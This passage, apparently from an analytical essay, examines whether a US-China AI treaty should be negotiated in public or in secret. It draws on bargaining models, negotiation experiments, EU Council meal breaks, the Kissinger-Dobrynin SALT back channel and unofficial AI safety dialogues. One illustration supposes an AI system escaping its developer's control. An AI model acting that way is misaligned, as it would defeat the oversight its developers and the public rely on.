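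Suppose constituents gain 4 from a good treaty and lose 6 from a bad one, and that open talks would produce no treaty. If their negotiator returns from closed talks with a bad treaty with probability *b*, and with a good one otherwise, closed talks are worth 4(1 − *b*) − 6*b* to them, or 4 − 10*b*. They should accept closed talks only if they put *b* below 0.4.

If the legislature can read the finished treaty before voting on ratification, and catches half of the bad ones, the average harm a bad treaty does to constituents falls from 6 to 3. They can then accept private negotiation as long as *b* is below about 0.57. This supports combining private drafting with a public text and a real vote, roughly the arrangement Wilson accepted in 1918. Some accountability is still lost, because legislators can't see what their negotiator turned down. If China had offered stricter inspections and she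 had declined them to please a developer, the treaty would not show it.

Governments could also publish their reasons. Kleine, in an early draft of *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of the EU's ministers, draws on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between transparency in process and transparency in rationale. Transparency in process lets outsiders follow how the negotiators reached a decision, while transparency in rationale gives them the facts and reasons behind it. A government could explain why it accepted a cap of a certain size without releasing a transcript of the bargaining. Citizens would still have to take its word that the reasons it gave were the real ones.

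### When an audience helps

The case for bargaining in private depends on an audience that punishes concessions. If the loss from visible concessions were 4 instead of 7, the negotiator would gain 1 even in an open meeting. She would accept the deal either way, so meeting in private would reduce accountability without any benefit.

An audience can also force a negotiator to accept an agreement he would rather avoid. Suppose a negotiator is close to his country's AI companies and would personally lose 1 unit from a treaty that most of his constituents want. If the talks are private, he refuses, blames the other side for the failure, and loses nothing. In public talks, his constituents would see him refuse and the damage to his reputation would be 4 units, so he agrees to the treaty and loses only 1.

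*The trade off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* describes how, in the EU too, the government chairing a meeting can use publicity to press others to drop arguments that serve only themselves. The political theorist Jon Elster called this effect the "civilising force of hypocrisy". It can remove some obstacles even if ministers remain just as selfish, as long as they find selfish arguments embarrassing to make in public. The article acknowledges that publicity can also discourage negotiators from changing their positions, and adds that James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, had already observed this.

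The decision to bargain in private depends partly on what the public wants from an AI treaty. If voters fear the technology more than they fear a rival's gains, the companies and officials who resist limits benefit most from private talks. Private talks protect the negotiators who would accept limits if voters mainly fear falling behind. Public opinion may well differ between the two countries, and from one article of the treaty to another.

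### Public commitments as leverage

In Stasavage's account, being watched hurts a negotiator, but a negotiator can also use it to advantage. This idea draws on the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models crises between states. A public threat makes it harder for a leader to back down, because doing so would bring a domestic political penalty, or "audience cost". A leader who was bluffing would be reluctant to take that risk, so a public threat is more believable than a private one.

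Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar applied the idea to bargaining in *Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). A government can get a better deal by announcing a minimum demand before the talks if it would be punished at home for accepting less, but the other government can do the same.

Suppose the two states have 10 points of benefit to divide. If neither makes a public demand, they split the points equally. If only one publicly demands 7, it gets 7, because the other knows how hard it would be for that government to accept less. If both demand 7, they settle for 5 each, and each loses half a point at home for every point it fell short, which leaves both with 4. Each cell of the table lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

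| | China makes no public demand | China publicly demands 7 |
|---|---|---|
| United States makes no public demand | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| United States publicly demands 7 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each state does better by making a public demand, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the other keeps quiet, and 4 instead of 3 if the other also makes a demand. So both make demands and get 4 each, though they would have got 5 each by keeping quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Leventoğlu and Tarar see the wish to escape it as one reason states negotiate in secret. A mutual promise to make no public demands is easier to monitor than most promises between rivals, because each side would see a breach at once.

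The dilemma arises when backing down would hurt both governments about equally. If only one of them has an audience that would punish it for backing down, that government has more leverage and would lose some of it by negotiating in private. An American negotiator facing a hostile Congress might therefore prefer to have Congress watching. The same audience also makes concessions harder later. Bessent publicly praised the American lead as a shield, so the administration will find it harder to defend any treaty that narrows that lead.

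Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, explains why private threats can work even though they are less believable. In his crisis model, both the state that makes a threat and the state that receives it have a domestic audience. A public threat may convince the receiver completely, but everyone can then see the receiver give in. The receiver can yield quietly to a private threat, so Kurizaki concludes that a private threat can be just as compelling. He illustrates the argument with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which the United States faced Britain and Canada at the start of the twentieth century.

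Suppose the receiver of a threat would lose 3 by yielding, another 4 if it were seen to yield, and 6 in a confrontation. It believes a public threat completely, but still resists because it would lose 6 by resisting and 7 by yielding. If the threat is private, the receiver thinks it is only 60 percent likely to be real. Its expected loss from resisting is then 3.6, so it yields in private and loses 3.

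Kurizaki modelled crises, where refusing to yield may lead to war. Treaty talks seldom involve such a stark choice, but his point about the receiver of a threat still applies. Once Beijing had publicly threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, any softening of the rule would have looked like a retreat under pressure. A private warning might have avoided this.

### One statement, two listeners

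In the models so far, the audience reacts to what a negotiator does. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied how having two listeners affects the honesty of what she says. Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true. In their model, one informed speaker can address two listeners separately or together, and each listener then acts on what it believes.

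A government is sometimes more honest when it speaks publicly. A government that is ahead in AI might tell its rival that it is behind, to get easier treaty terms worth, say, 3. A government that is behind might tell investors that it is ahead, to attract money worth 4. In separate private conversations, either lie would benefit the government, so neither listener should believe what it says. If it must instead make one public statement to both, pretending to be behind still gains 3 from the rival but loses 4 from discouraged investors. Pretending to be ahead gains 4 from investors but loses 5 through harsher treaty terms. Neither lie now benefits the government, so both listeners can believe the statement, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

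In other cases, a second listener prevents two parties from communicating honestly when they would have done so in private. This effect is called subversion. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer's government may want to give its rival an accurate warning, because both countries gain from containing the accident. In public, the government would have a reason to play the accident down, because customers and voters would also be listening. The rival would know this and discount the public statement.

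Whether to bargain in private depends on the subject. American officials suspect China of exaggerating its weakness, and public claims about capability may be more reliable than private ones because investors can hear them. Warnings about accidents are better suited to a private channel. A negotiation that covers both subjects might need to be partly public and partly private.

### Experiments with watched negotiators

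Psychologists have tested the simplest prediction, that people bargain harder when their own side is watching. In an early experiment, *Looking Tough* (1979), Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton had constituents watch their negotiators. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, reviews later work by Peter Carnevale and others. When constituents could see the bargaining, negotiators used more threats and arguments and tried more often to raise their own status. In a 1981 experiment by Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, being watched reduced cooperation even when the constituents did not hold their negotiator accountable for the settlement.

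Other experiments varied whether negotiators were accountable, meaning that they had to justify themselves to constituents who would then evaluate or reward them. Gelfand and Realo (1999) summarise two decades of these experiments in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*. In a 1972 study by Benton, two sides divided a fixed amount, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Accountable negotiators took longer, rejected more offers and made fewer concessions than unaccountable ones, and their outcomes were more unequal. A 1981 experiment used a problem in which both sides could gain by trading across issues, as states could trade a training cap for inspections. High accountability led to more threats, more fixed positions and worse outcomes.

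Part of the effect seems to come from representatives assuming that their constituents want them to compete. Gelfand and Realo cite an early study in which representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives did. In 1973, Benton and Druckman told some representatives to cooperate and others to compete, and gave a third group no instructions. The uninstructed representatives behaved much like those told to compete. If diplomats make the same assumption, a legislature could reduce posturing without the talks being held in private, for instance by passing a resolution saying it would welcome a compromise on AI limits. No one appears to have tried this on an AI treaty.

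Gelfand and Realo concluded from two studies that accountability does not necessarily make people competitive. They expected it to push people towards whatever their own culture considers normal. In the first study, white and Asian American students bargained under high or low accountability. In the second, American and Estonian students responded to a written scenario. In both, the effect of accountability depended on how collectivist the participants were, meaning how far they defined themselves through their groups. The studies are weak evidence that Chinese officials become more cooperative when Beijing is watching, because the participants were students in the United States and Estonia, and because Gelfand and Realo expected collectivists to cooperate mainly with members of their own group, which would not include an American delegation.

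Putnam and colleagues report that men relied on contentious tactics under surveillance, while women were more contentious than men when nobody was watching.

*Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) found that accountability to constituents made lone negotiators competitive, as in the earlier studies, but did not have this effect on teams. Team members shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the result. States send teams to draft treaties, so experiments on lone negotiators may overstate how much a delegation will posture. They may better describe a minister such as Bessent, who cannot easily spread the blame for a concession on chips across his staff.

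### How EU ministers moved their bargaining to lunch

The best data on real governments come from the EU's Council of Ministers, where ministers from the member states negotiate European laws. This is not the Council of Europe, which drafted the AI convention. The Council of Ministers gradually became more open to the public, so researchers can compare how it worked before and after.

Until the late 1990s, Kleine recounts, the public could not see the Council's agendas, minutes or votes, although well-connected journalists and lobbyists could usually find out what had happened. The Guardian challenged the secrecy in court in 1994. The Council replied that its members often had to move from their positions, sometimes abandoning national instructions, and would hesitate to do so if the minutes might become public. Stasavage makes the same argument, but the Council had a stake in the secrecy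 it was defending. It lost the case. A 2001 regulation made public access to documents the rule, and the 2009 Lisbon Treaty opened legislative debates to live video. The EU also admitted many new members, and the meetings became crowded. One official told Kleine that ministers had begun to read out prepared statements.

The frank discussion moved to meals. Only one person from each delegation, usually the minister, attends a working lunch. Nobody takes minutes or circulates papers, and officials in other rooms cannot listen in. Kleine counted 2,270 Council meetings and 790 meal breaks between 1990 and 2018. The number of meetings stayed close to 39 every half-year, but the share with a meal break rose markedly around 1995, 2000 and 2005. Over these meals, foreign ministers often discussed the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and finance ministers discussed trade and taxation.

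At a 2013 meeting on farm policy, the government chairing the talks paused a public session for lunch. Afterwards, the chair announced that the ministers had reached a compromise and summarised it without saying which of them had given way. By using a break in a public meeting this way, the ministers created almost exactly the situation in which Stasavage's negotiator loses 2 instead of 7.

In *Negotiating with your mouth full*, Kleine and Samuel Huntington (2024) extended the data to 2019 and found that the use of informal breaks correlates with transparency reforms and with hostility to the EU at home. The second correlation fits the idea that ministers hide from audiences that would punish them, but it may not be robust, since Kleine's earlier draft reported only a weak association between meal breaks and domestic conflict.

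There are other reasons for caution. Two of the increases came at about the time that new countries joined, so ministers may have moved talks to lunch because meetings were more crowded rather than because they were more public. The share of meetings with meals also dropped around 2013, four years after the Lisbon Treaty brought in live video, which would be unexpected if openness alone explained the meals. And the data cover only the meals that the Council's staff chose to report. The staff may have reported fewer of the early lunches because, while full meetings were secret, it hardly mattered whether ministers settled something in the meeting or over lunch. However, officials assured Kleine that the reporting practice had not changed.

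It is harder to establish whether lunches lead to more agreements. Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement*, say that lunches make agreement easier. Kleine's draft bases a similar conclusion largely on interviews with senior Council officials, who had reasons to defend the way they worked. The pandemic offered a rough test. When ministers stopped meeting in person in 2020, the lunches stopped too, and ministers handed more of the work to their ambassadors, who still met face to face. This suggests that ministers valued the private setting enough to replace it, but it is not evidence that laws would have failed without it.

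The experience suggests that governments drafting an AI treaty can open the formal sessions and still bargain in private. Outsiders might then know less than if the sessions had stayed closed, because governments can keep minutes of a closed session and may release them years later, whereas a deal made over dinner may leave no record of who conceded what. The published drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention gave critics more to work with than an open session at which delegates read out statements would have.

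### Which reasons for secrecy people accept

A government that negotiates in secret has to justify this at home. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, tested several justifications in a survey experiment with American adults. She first measured their attitudes to secrecy in security and economic agreements. She then randomly varied the government's stated reason for secrecy: that it made success more likely, that it protected sensitive information, or that the government expected criticism from opponents at home or abroad.

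The respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy improved the chances of an agreement. They found it less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid domestic criticism.

These preferences create a problem for the negotiator in Stasavage's model. Secrecy makes agreement more likely in the model because it shields her from criticism at home, so the most acceptable reason for secrecy and the least acceptable one apply to the same talks. A government will naturally say that secrecy helps the talks succeed, its opponents will say that it is hiding, and both can be right. Respondents in an experiment who hear only one of these reasons may react differently from voters who hear both sides argue for months.

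AI negotiators could often truthfully give the other acceptable reason for secrecy, which is security. Publicly discussing how to detect a secret training run would reveal what each country's intelligence services can see, and discussing how to protect an AI model from theft would help thieves. But this reason covers only parts of a treaty. A government would struggle to explain why the general size of a cap, or the list of companies exempt from it, is similarly sensitive. If it cited security to keep the whole draft secret and the public later learned that most of the text was harmless, people would probably be less willing to believe it the next time.

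### Agreement without trust

The evidence for private bargaining is mostly about reaching agreement, and the evidence on its drawbacks is mostly about approval at home, so neither directly addresses trust between states. The laboratory studies compared the tactics and outcomes of people who had no treaty to enforce. EU ministers meet dozens of times a year under a common court, which the United States and China do not have, so the ministers can make concessions over lunch without wondering whether the others will honour the result.

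The first numerical example has the same gap. The negotiator gains 3 by accepting the deal in private, but private and public talks differ only in how they affect her reputation at home. The calculation doesn't measure whether China will keep its side of the deal, and her country needs the same trust before signing in either case.

Private talks might raise that estimate indirectly. When both governments posture in public, each has trouble telling whether the other wants a treaty. In private, a willing government can at least say which limits it would accept. But an unwilling government can say the same thing just as easily, so the other side may still have no reason to believe what it hears.

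Researchers could measure trust more directly by asking officials, before and after open and closed rounds, how likely they think the other side is to comply. They would also need to ask governments that aren't taking part in the talks. Myrick's respondents were judging their own government's secrecy, and Americans who accept a private negotiation because it protects sensitive information may feel differently when Chinese and European officials are negotiating a treaty that would limit American companies.

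## Choosing the channel

A government that decides to bargain in private still has to choose who will negotiate, and therefore which of its own people will know about the talks. It can hide the talks from voters but brief its ministries, or hide them even from its own foreign minister. The choice also affects how much the other side can rely on a promise, because only some negotiators can commit their state.

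| Form | Who can commit the state | Who does not know | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed formal delegations | The head of delegation, within written instructions | The public and states outside the talks | Deadlock, because ministries at home must approve each new position |
| Back channel between leaders' envoys | The leader, through the envoy | Most ministers and officials, the legislature, allies | The envoys overlook something, or people at home reject the result |
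| Both together | The envoy on principles, the delegation on details | Often the delegation itself | The two channels contradict each other |
| Unofficial dialogue | Nobody | The public, until the participants issue a statement | Governments ignore it |

Wanis-St. John defines back-channel negotiations as officially sanctioned talks that the parties hold in secret, alongside or instead of their acknowledged talks. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, adds that enemies also use them to find out whether formal talks are feasible. American and Iranian officials, for example, met secretly in Oman before the 2013 nuclear agreement.

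### The deadlock over missile defences

Perhaps the best-documented back channel in arms control linked Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. It ran alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The formal talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one.

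By the end of 1970 the delegations were stuck on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming missiles. A defence that can stop 100 warheads gives the other side a reason to build 100 more, so both governments saw a case for limiting defences. They disagreed about whether to limit offensive missiles at the same time. As Garrity and Mahan explain in *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviet Union was adding land-based missiles fast, and in December 1970 it formally proposed an agreement on ABMs alone. The United States had stopped adding missiles, although it was starting to fit several warheads to each one. It also planned up to 12 defensive sites under a programme called Safeguard, which Nixon and Kissinger saw as their bargaining chip. If they gave it up in a separate agreement, they would have little left to offer Moscow for halting its build-up.

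Some American officials wanted to accept the Soviet offer, arguing that once both sides had strictly limited their defences, neither would feel pressure to build more missiles to overcome them. Any new American proposal would therefore have had to get through a dispute inside the government before it reached the Soviets, and leaks had already given the press the outlines of that dispute. According to Wanis-St. John's review, Kissinger later gave three reasons for moving negotiations into the White House: pressure from Congress, leaks by diplomats, and "bureaucratic indiscipline", by which he meant the State Department's daily departures from White House policy.

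### From 9 January to 20 May 1971

Kissinger made his proposal at the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviets kept working on offensive limits and started no new land-based intercontinental missiles until the two sides had formally agreed on those limits. Nixon and the Soviet leaders would record this bargain in an exchange of letters, and the formal delegations would fill in the details.

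Dobrynin answered on 23 January that Moscow would quite possibly accept. In February he confirmed that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed in principle, although it still preferred a deal on ABMs alone. The channel then went quiet while the party prepared for and held its congress, and Dobrynin spent much of the next two months in Moscow. In late April Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had accepted the basic terms.

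The channel broke the deadlock partly because each envoy could reach the people who made the decisions. Dobrynin remarked in May that in nine years he had never before seen his whole government work on each sentence of a text. Both sides could also make concessions in private. Washington had wanted one comprehensive agreement but settled for a treaty on defences with a temporary freeze on some offensive weapons, while Moscow gave up its demand to deal with defences alone. Kissinger could also use issues outside Smith's authority as leverage. He was ready to delay separate talks on the status of Berlin, which he believed Moscow was anxious to settle.

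Smith later disputed how much Kissinger had won. In his memoirs, which Garrity and Mahan cite, he wrote that the Soviets had insisted on linking offence and defence from the start, and had only partly moved away from this in late 1970. If he was right, Kissinger's breakthrough largely recovered a position that Moscow had held a year earlier, and the formal delegation might have recovered it too. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in Cornell University Press's biography of Smith's colleague Paul Nitze, credits the delegation with a 1970 formula that left American bombers and shorter-range missiles in Europe out of the count, to the eventual advantage of the United States.

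### When the two channels crossed

When the delegations met again in Vienna on 15 March, Smith did not know about the back channel. At a dinner on 4 May, Semenov suggested combining an ABM agreement with restraint on land-based missiles. Smith reported that Semenov had spoken from a written brief and on new instructions. That Sunday, Semenov talked to him for five hours on a boat trip. Smith believed he was hearing a new Soviet proposal, but much of it resembled the offer his own government had secretly made in January.

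Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain, and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode reproduces the transcript. Smith expected instructions for a reply, but Kissinger had kept his private talks with Dobrynin secret and could not tell Smith to disregard what Semenov had said. He told Dobrynin that "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks, but he also said that Moscow had told Semenov not to talk.

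The American records conflict on what Semenov had done. Garrity and Mahan report from the White House tapes that Nixon and Kissinger were angry because they believed the Soviets had formally proposed in Vienna something that Kissinger had already rejected. On the telephone, however, Kissinger admitted that there was no formal text, and complained that the proposal was identical to what he and Dobrynin had discussed. The timing of the freeze is the most likely explanation. Smith understood Semenov to mean that the two sides would conclude the freeze and the ABM agreement at the same time, which was close to Kissinger's plan. But according to a telegram that Dobrynin read out, Semenov had said only that the freeze would follow an ABM agreement, a sequence Kissinger had refused.

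The envoys also misunderstood each other about the number of defensive sites. Kissinger said that junior Soviet delegates had deliberately ruled out both three and four Safeguard sites, and so seemed open to two. Dobrynin first replied that the delegates had instructions on this, and later that they were just "fishing". Since he and Kissinger had left the number open, neither could say whether two sites would contradict their understanding. The 1972 treaty allowed each side two.

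Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon could only conclude that Moscow was either confused or deliberately trying to bypass him or turn his own officials against him. Dobrynin assured him that it was neither. With a single formal channel, Kissinger could have asked Smith to find out what Semenov meant. Instead, he had to take Dobrynin's word. The secrecy was meant to help the two governments deal frankly, but it had given Nixon a new reason to suspect bad faith.

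### Telling the Secretary of State

Nixon and Kissinger did not break the news to Smith, Secretary of State William Rogers or Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird until 19 May, one day before the public announcement. Kissinger saw Smith early that morning, just before Nixon saw Rogers, so that Smith would have no chance to warn Rogers. Rogers said little but was clearly upset. To prepare for this moment, Nixon had vaguely mentioned to him in February that he might be "writing a letter or something", and he now cited that remark as evidence that he had consulted Rogers. In the afternoon Nixon received the leading members of the delegation and asked them how the talks were going, without telling them what he had agreed.

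Secrecy also left Nixon dependent on Kissinger's reports, because he had nobody else in the channel to ask. Kissinger told him that Smith had reacted very positively, but Smith remembered trying to make the best of a procedure he disliked and pointing out several gaps, including the absence of any freeze on submarine-launched missiles. Nixon himself suspected that Kissinger's position on SALT owed much to his rivalry with Rogers.

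In the joint statement of 20 May, the two governments said that "together with" an ABM agreement they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Within days the Soviet delegation in Vienna argued that the two sides should finish negotiating the ABM agreement before they turned to the freeze on offensive weapons, and then conclude both at once. The Americans wanted to negotiate the two in parallel.

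Kissinger had foreseen this problem. On 12 and 13 May, according to the U.S. State Department record, he asked Dobrynin to strengthen the leaders' letter by saying that the two sides would "work on" the freeze instead of "discussing" it. Dobrynin said consulting Moscow again would take another two weeks and offered a spoken assurance, which Kissinger advised Nixon to accept. Nixon was unhappy that he could get nothing more formal, but he went ahead with the announcement.

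Working out the details took another year. Kissinger had to use the back channel again, flying secretly to Moscow in April 1972, a month before Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two agreements. Meanwhile, the delegations had to work amid leaks, including the publication of the American negotiating position in July 1971.

Nixon and Kissinger maintained that the normal process could never have produced SALT. Smith and other supporters of arms control blamed Nixon and Kissinger's methods for serious omissions, above all the failure to limit missiles with several warheads. Garrity and Mahan acknowledge that the tapes cannot settle this dispute. But Smith noticed the submarine gap as soon as he learned of the terms, so bringing him in sooner could have exposed it while there was still time to bargain. Envoys drafting an AI treaty could just as easily agree to cap training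 runs and forget to cover distillation. A single technical adviser in the channel would probably catch that omission, but would also be one more person who might leak.

### A walk in the woods

Kissinger spoke for his president, but in 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, made an offer that nobody had approved.

The Soviet Union had deployed mobile SS-20 missiles that could reach every capital in Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying American missiles from 1983, both slow cruise missiles and fast Pershing II ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan had publicly proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would deploy no new missiles if Moscow dismantled all of its own. Nitze thought this was a good opening position but that the Soviets would never accept it, and he feared that European governments would lose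 their nerve before the deployment date.

*A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of Cornell University Press's biography of Paul Nitze, describes how he met the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, outside Geneva on 17 July 1982. Nitze showed him papers setting out his assumptions, possible concessions and 15 elements of a compromise. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. The American launchers would carry only cruise missiles, so NATO would give up the Pershing II. The Soviets would sharply cut their SS-20s in Europe and freeze those in Asia. Nitze had not cleared any of this with the White House or the State Department, though he believed Reagan had given him authority to explore any significant movement.

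Officials in Washington took the idea seriously enough to debate it. But a White House memorandum of 29 July warned that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions and might have undercut the zero option. By showing Kvitsinsky a compromise, he had suggested that the United States had a fallback position, although no one in authority had adopted one. Opponents also disliked giving up NATO's fast missiles while the Soviets kept some of theirs. The administration rejected the package in September, and Kvitsinsky brought back Moscow's rejection later that month.

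The public learned of the walk on 16 January 1983, when the New York Times published details and reported that it was one reason for the dismissal of Eugene Rostow, the head of the US arms control agency, who had supported Nitze. Nitze kept his job. In November 1983 the Soviets leaked word that Nitze had made another proposal, and American officials presumed the Soviets wanted to divide the allies and damage his standing at home. Nitze lost all respect for Kvitsinsky, which ended the intimacy that had made the walk possible. The Soviets walked out of the talks later that month.

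The biography suggests that Nitze's approach had won by March 1983, when Reagan offered an interim agreement that would have let both sides keep some missiles. But that offer set equal numbers of warheads and kept the Pershing II, so it only loosely resembled Nitze's package. In 1987 the two governments agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories. Those terms were much closer to the ones Nitze had considered hopeless. ADST credits the agreement to NATO's unity, Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and Moscow's wish to be rid of the Pershing IIs. Nitze's package might have calmed a dangerous period, but it might also have left missiles in Europe that the later treaty removed.

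### Why early breakthroughs can sour

*The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation, summarises Wanis-St. John's research on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations. He concluded that secret talks can produce an early breakthrough but give diminishing returns when leaders rely on them too often. In an earlier paper, *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*, he observed that back-channel envoys can go beyond rigid official positions, but that what they say has little binding force. This freedom helps at the start of talks but becomes a weakness when governments need firm commitments.

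Secrecy also postpones the bargaining at home. Leaders avoid a fight with their domestic opponents by not telling them about the talks, but those opponents may later have to vote for the agreement or carry it out. With each further secret round, more people find out that their leaders bypassed them. Wanis-St. John's review cites Aharon Klieman, a scholar of Israeli diplomacy, who warned that back channels can cause administrative confusion and that leaks from them can create mistrust. Officials experienced some of both in May 1971.

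In Wanis-St. John's main example, Israeli and Palestinian envoys met secretly in Norway while open talks stalled, and in September 1993 their leaders signed a declaration of principles. Both sides kept using secret channels for the interim agreements, but he notes in *Peace Processes Secret Negotiations* that those agreements proved hard to carry out. Secrecy may have added to the difficulty by leaving opponents unprepared. Violence also damaged the process, and in 1995 an Israeli extremist murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin for his peace policy. It is therefore hard to say how much better a more open process would have done.

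Pruitt agrees that heavy reliance on back channels can produce flimsy agreements with too narrow a base, but thinks leaders can avoid this by taking the time to assemble a broad central coalition. He and two other psychologists whose work Wanis-St. John reviews advised mediators to begin behind closed doors and open up once agreement is near, when an audience makes it harder for the parties to back out. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting*, are more favourable, calling back channels a critical means for enemies to find cooperative solutions. Their example was the crisis between the United States and North Korea, which was at the early stage where Wanis-St. John also expects secrecy to help.

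### Whom democracies send

The envoy's rank may also matter. Kaya Uyar (2025), in *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations*, collected data on secret contacts between democratic governments and rebel groups in 56 conflicts from 1970 to 2015. She compared the number of terrorist attacks by rebels in years when a president, prime minister, minister or military officer took part with the number in other years. There were about 18 percent fewer attacks when a senior representative took part, or 23 percent fewer after she adjusted for factors such as mediation and foreign support for the rebels.

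Her explanation is that a government can disown a junior envoy if the talks become public, but can hardly disown a minister. Sending a minister therefore risks political damage that an insincere government would prefer to avoid. Causation may also run the other way, with governments sending ministers once they have signs that the rebels are ready to stop. She controlled for the previous year's attacks, but this helps only if those signs appear in the attack figures. One of her own examples fits the theory poorly. She attributes the violence after the IRA's 1972 ceasefires to the group's distrust of the British government, yet a British cabinet minister, William Whitelaw, met IRA leaders that July, and the truce collapsed within days.

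Kaya Uyar studied only democracies, so her results may not carry over to talks between nuclear powers. Kissinger was senior enough that a leak would have embarrassed Nixon, but Dobrynin's government faced no voters. An American president would learn less from the rank of a Chinese envoy if Beijing could more easily contain a scandal at home.

### The channels nobody hears about

Researchers can study only the secret channels they know about, and they are more likely to know about the successful ones, because participants want credit for a success and write memoirs about it. When talks fail, both governments often prefer to say nothing, and they may be able to deny that the talks took place.

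A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose governments open 100 back channels and 30 succeed. If researchers eventually hear about 80 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, they will find 24 successes and 14 failures and calculate a success rate of 63 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent.

The Kissinger-Dobrynin channel is exceptionally well documented, and few failed channels have probably left as many records. Nixon secretly taped about 100 conversations that touched on SALT between February and May 1971. Both envoys published memoirs, and the source notes in the U.S. State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship* list Kissinger's written records of the meetings, some of them marked "Exclusively Eyes Only". The tapes and most of these records are American, though, so historians can follow Nixon's suspicions almost day by day but know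 much less about what the Politburo thought it had agreed to.

Some failures do become known. The walk in the woods became public because of a quarrel in Washington. Kaya Uyar found 95 secret contacts between Colombia and the ELN rebel group from 1982 until the president acknowledged talks in 2014. But she relied on memoirs, declassified papers, journalism and academic studies, so her data also lack any contacts that nobody disclosed.

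Governments' reasons for choosing secrecy can also bias comparisons of open and secret talks. They may open a back channel because the formal talks are failing, which makes the back channel look less effective than it is, or because both leaders already want a deal, which makes it look more effective. Nixon and Brezhnev, for example, each had political reasons to want an agreement by 1972. A comparison that ignores such motives cannot measure how much the channel contributed.

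### Unofficial dialogue: the Pugwash precedent

Unofficial dialogue brings together scientists, scholars and former officials who speak only for themselves. They can carry ideas, but their government may not want them to. In an example from Kaya Uyar, a former British general contacted an IRA leader on his own initiative and reported that the group was willing to negotiate, but the responsible minister told him to withdraw.

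The best-known precedent is Pugwash, a series of conferences named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up this unofficial proposal in a letter to President John F. Kennedy and offered to accept a few stations on Soviet soil. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to add, and their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

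Pugwash meetings may also have helped lead to SALT. At these meetings in the 1960s, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders rejected this argument in 1967, yet by December 1970 they were proposing limits on missile defences alone. The scientists may have helped to persuade them, but the size of the planned American system also gave Soviet leaders a simpler reason to change their position.

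### Unofficial dialogues on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, deliberately follow this model. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for agreements between national safety authorities on matters such as incident reporting. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that states could verify. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary, which is modest but useful because delegations cannot argue productively over a word that means different things in their two languages.

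Some of the scientists' language resembles what governments later said, but the dates give little reason to think that governments borrowed it. In November 2026 Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control", which matches the aim of the Shanghai statement. China's government had already used that phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Beijing meeting. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles the Venice proposal, but American officials had noticed in November 2023 that Xi was interested in an emergency line.

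The understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is the most plausible case of unofficial talks influencing official ones, because the Brookings and Tsinghua group had been discussing military AI for five years by then. The United States had adopted the principle for its own forces in 2022, so the new element in Lima was China's agreement. Unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials get used to the idea, but the official wording would be the same if they had not. None of the US-Chinese texts so far includes the scientists' more demanding proposals, the red lines on what AI systems may do.

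## Making private assurances believable

In May 1971 Nixon settled for a spoken assurance from Dobrynin, and within days the Soviet delegation was arguing for taking up the issues in a different order. A rival should believe such an assurance only to the extent that honest states, which would rather keep an agreement than exploit it, are more likely than cheating states to give one.

### What a promise adds to trust

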